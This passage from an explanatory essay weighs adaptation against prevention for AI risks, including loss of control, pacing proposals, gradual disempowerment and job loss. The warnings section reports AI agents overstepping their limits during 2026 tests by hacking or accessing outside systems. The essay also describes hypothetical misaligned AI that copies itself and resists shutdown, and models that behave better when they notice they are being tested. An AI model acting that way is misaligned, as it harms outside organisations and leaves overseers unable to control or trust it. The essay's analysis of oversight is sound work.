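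The calculation also leaves out what happens after a successful release. Surveillance, respirators and vaccines could then keep deaths in the hundreds rather than the millions. Society could recover and learn from all but the worst attacks, so the case for adaptation is stronger here than the phrase "one failure is too many" suggests. Governments have to pay for adaptation before there is an attack to learn from, but they can practise on natural epidemics.

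### Sudden and slow loss of control

Toner's case for adaptation doesn't cover the danger that people lose control of AI itself, which could happen in two quite different ways.

In a sudden loss of control, a very capable AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, which researchers call misalignment. It might copy itself to computers its developers don't control, resist being switched off and gain power within days or weeks, so every defence would have to be in place beforehand. Remedies would also be unreliable because the system, unlike a virus, could deliberately obstruct them.

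People could gradually lose influence to AI without anyone intending harm or any system resisting human control. Bernardi and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI because it seems quicker or better than the people it replaces. Human staff then find the results too complicated to check, so their employers buy AI auditors as well. Each step may look sensible on its own, but in the end AI makes the important decisions and nobody can overrule it.

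The slow version leaves time to notice and respond, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest several responses:

- Regulators could keep AI out of certain high-stakes decisions until trials show it can be trusted, as they do with new medicines.
- The law could require a person to approve some decisions. A bill in the US Senate in 2023 proposed this for launching nuclear weapons.
- Employers could audit AI decisions before acting on them, and the law could protect staff who report problems.
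- Government agencies could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its post, much as competition authorities act against companies that hurt consumers.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't claim they would work. Human approval looks the most likely to fail, because people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, and an official who approves 200 recommendations a day may stop reading them. The power to remove a system is more useful, but only while the agency can still do the work without that system.

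Tests for sudden loss of control can easily miss a gradual loss of human influence. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside four companies that had agreed to the assessment. Such an assessment would not detect a ministry that had quietly lost the ability to question its software.

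### Warning from small failures

People learned to make cars and aircraft safer by studying crashes. The same approach could work for AI if small failures of control reliably came before large ones and somebody noticed them.

Several small failures occurred in the summer of 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent under testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said on 18 August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Britain's AISI had reported another case, in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

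These failures were useful because they led AISI to stop giving models internet access as standard in such tests and OpenAI to change its plans. The testers had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's general-release models have, so what the public learned about the model's behaviour came from a setting riskier than ordinary use.

Anthropic's own incidents show how slowly a warning can arrive. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) found three of the incidents. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic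 only discovered it in August, when it was collecting material for METR and found transcripts the search had missed.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring about past models if Claude is good at judging other Claude models. It is much weaker evidence about the next model, which may be able to do things that no earlier one could.

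The best outside check on how Anthropic reads such evidence came in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

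Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, that reassurance will no longer hold once they improve enough. Somebody has to notice when that happens, and this is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

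The public can't fully check that judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure about it too. An early-warning line is of limited use if experts with access to the data can't agree whether a model has crossed it.

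Small failures may also not appear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities and notice tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A model that recognises a test and behaves well will produce no small failure to study.

Visible failures deserve a strong response, but their absence is poor evidence of safety, because an AI system may behave more carefully when it is being monitored. Road engineers don't face this problem, since counting crashes doesn't change how a car behaves.

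### Slowing development to gain time

If warnings come late and defences take years to build, one response is to slow AI development. Slowing down is a form of prevention, but many of its supporters want it mainly because it would give the rest of society more time to adapt.

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories. It says that society may need the option to gain time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

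In November Amodei made more specific proposals, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a separate run of the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a stricter plan, which limits how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable.

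| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
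| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI progress accelerates sharply | Larsen and Dean |

A six-week delay gains so little because it holds up only one training run. Researchers keep working, with help from existing models, and have better methods ready when the run begins. Waiting periods lose much of their effect for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

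The figures are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm his, because both depend on the same model. Anthropic also meant the six weeks for work on security and alignment, and that time could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

In the timing condition, these measures increase the warning time and the delay before a capability spreads. An extra two or three days would make no difference to a vaccine factory or a water utility, but a few extra months might let Mozilla fix another batch of flaws in its browser. Of the measures in the table, only the cap on computing power gains enough time for slower defences. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use that year to set up a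 lasting agreement.

The dispute over pacing is about how hard the underlying problem is. Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing down a little doesn't help and that the driver has to stop.

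People who think engineers can solve alignment soon will see pacing as a way to give them time, while those who think nobody yet knows how to solve it will want a halt with no fixed end, a plan in which adaptation has little part. Toner's objection to long-lasting controls applies less here than to misuse, because few organisations can build the most advanced models. She considers export controls on chips much more realistic for that purpose.

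### When the institutions that adapt become weaker

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, questions whether governments, courts and voters will use extra time well, as proposals to gain time assume they will.

Some argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and artists and newspapers need audiences. People can also vote, strike or take their money elsewhere, and these powers work because refusing to cooperate hurts the institution. If AI can do the work people do now, an institution can neglect people and still prosper.

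A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies, for example, has less reason to care what its citizens think. Losses of human influence also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them, and AI-made news and entertainment may make it harder for people to see what is happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system does what its owner wants, so they don't think ordinary alignment research is enough.

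If they are right, the harm would fall on the institutions that are supposed to identify it and respond, and each year of delay would leave them less able or less willing to act. None of the earlier cases posed this problem for adaptation. Britain reduced road deaths because voters, ministers and police stayed in charge while they learned. Leaded petrol damaged children's brains, but the US Environmental Protection Agency was still able to ban it.

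A good reply is that people can have power without being economically useful. Most pensioners don't work, yet governments in rich democracies protect pensions carefully because pensioners vote. People would still own property and have legal rights, and they could use AI to follow what officials are doing. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow adoption also supports this reply, because if organisations take decades to reorganise around AI, voters will have many elections to object.

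The example of pensioners is only partly reassuring, because they live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire one day. Oil states are a closer comparison. Many of their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much, and many are undemocratic. But Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, stayed a democracy. Oil states differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives a reason to put protections in place while people have bargaining power, for example by settling who gets the income from AI before most of it goes to a few owners.

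Nobody has measured gradual disempowerment, and its early stages might look like ordinary gains in efficiency. The argument identifies a way adaptation could fail but gives no good basis for estimating how likely that is.

### Job loss

Adaptation is the normal policy for job loss, and few people propose anything else. Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of a lost wage, retraining prepares people for different work, and transfers such as tax credits or a basic income help those who earn little. Bernardi and colleagues point out that generous compensation could in principle leave people financially better off than their old jobs did.

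Adaptation has a mixed record even for ordinary job losses. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan reported that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25% less several years later. The United States pays to retrain workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, but an official evaluation found that participants earned less than similar workers over the following four years. Benjamin Hyman later compared applicants who happened to get strict or lenient case investigators. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. His comparison is probably better, because people who choose retraining may have worse prospects to begin with.

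So far AI has not put much strain on these systems. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepts their view that its effects on work are slow. Thompson cites unemployment below 5%, average economic growth, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. Kapoor and Narayanan say the effects are slow because a company has to wait for usable products, reorganise its work and deal with regulation before AI can replace many of its staff.

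Fast and widespread job loss could break the usual tools. Insurance works when most people are paying in and few are claiming. If a tax on wages pays for the benefits, the required tax rate is

**t = b × u / (1 − u)**

where u is the share of workers without a job and b is the share of the average wage that they receive. This assumes that everyone would earn the same wage.

| Share of workers without a job | Tax on wages needed to replace half of lost pay |
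|---|---|
| 4% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 33.3% |

The rate rises faster than unemployment because each lost job adds a claimant and removes a taxpayer. A country where AI did so much of the work might be richer, but more of its income would be profit. The government would have to tax the owners, some of them abroad, instead of the remaining workers. The US federal tax system would need a large overhaul, since payroll taxes alone bring in about a third of federal revenue.

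The speed of job losses also matters. In the spring of 2020, more than six million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits in a single week. Some state computer systems failed, and many people waited weeks or months for money. Retraining takes even longer, and it works only if people can learn a new job before AI can do that one too. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a major disruption could cause mass discontent and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

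Transfers also depend on politics. When a government payment replaces a wage, the worker loses a contract and relies on a promise that a later parliament can break. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments will need their citizens less, these payments may be least secure when people most depend on them. Shares in the companies or funds that profit from AI might protect people better, because taking away property is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

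### Measuring readiness

Governments would find it easier to decide what to pay for if they knew how prepared they were. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring this country by country, with statistics that already exist where possible. They sort them into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm worse, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services.
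- Coping capacity covers what a country can use straight after a shock, such as emergency teams, medical stockpiles and people who can repair computer systems.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA and plans for training security staff.

They tried the framework on Australia and found several things to improve, including health stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological orders, and security practices across government. They didn't give Australia a score. Without an agreed standard or results for other countries, they couldn't say whether it was prepared enough. They often had trouble getting recent data and found no cybersecurity index with useful detail.

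For biological risks they relied partly on the Global Health Security Index, which has a mixed record. In 2019 the index ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness, but both then had many more COVID-19 deaths per person than some countries ranked far below them. Later studies that adjusted for age and unreported deaths found that higher scores did go with fewer deaths. Still, the index measured laboratories and plans better than it measured whether leaders would use them in time.

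The trial version of the framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues want to add other risks, but loss of control will be difficult to include. A country can count its respirators, but there is no agreed measure of whether its officials could still overrule the AI systems that advise them.
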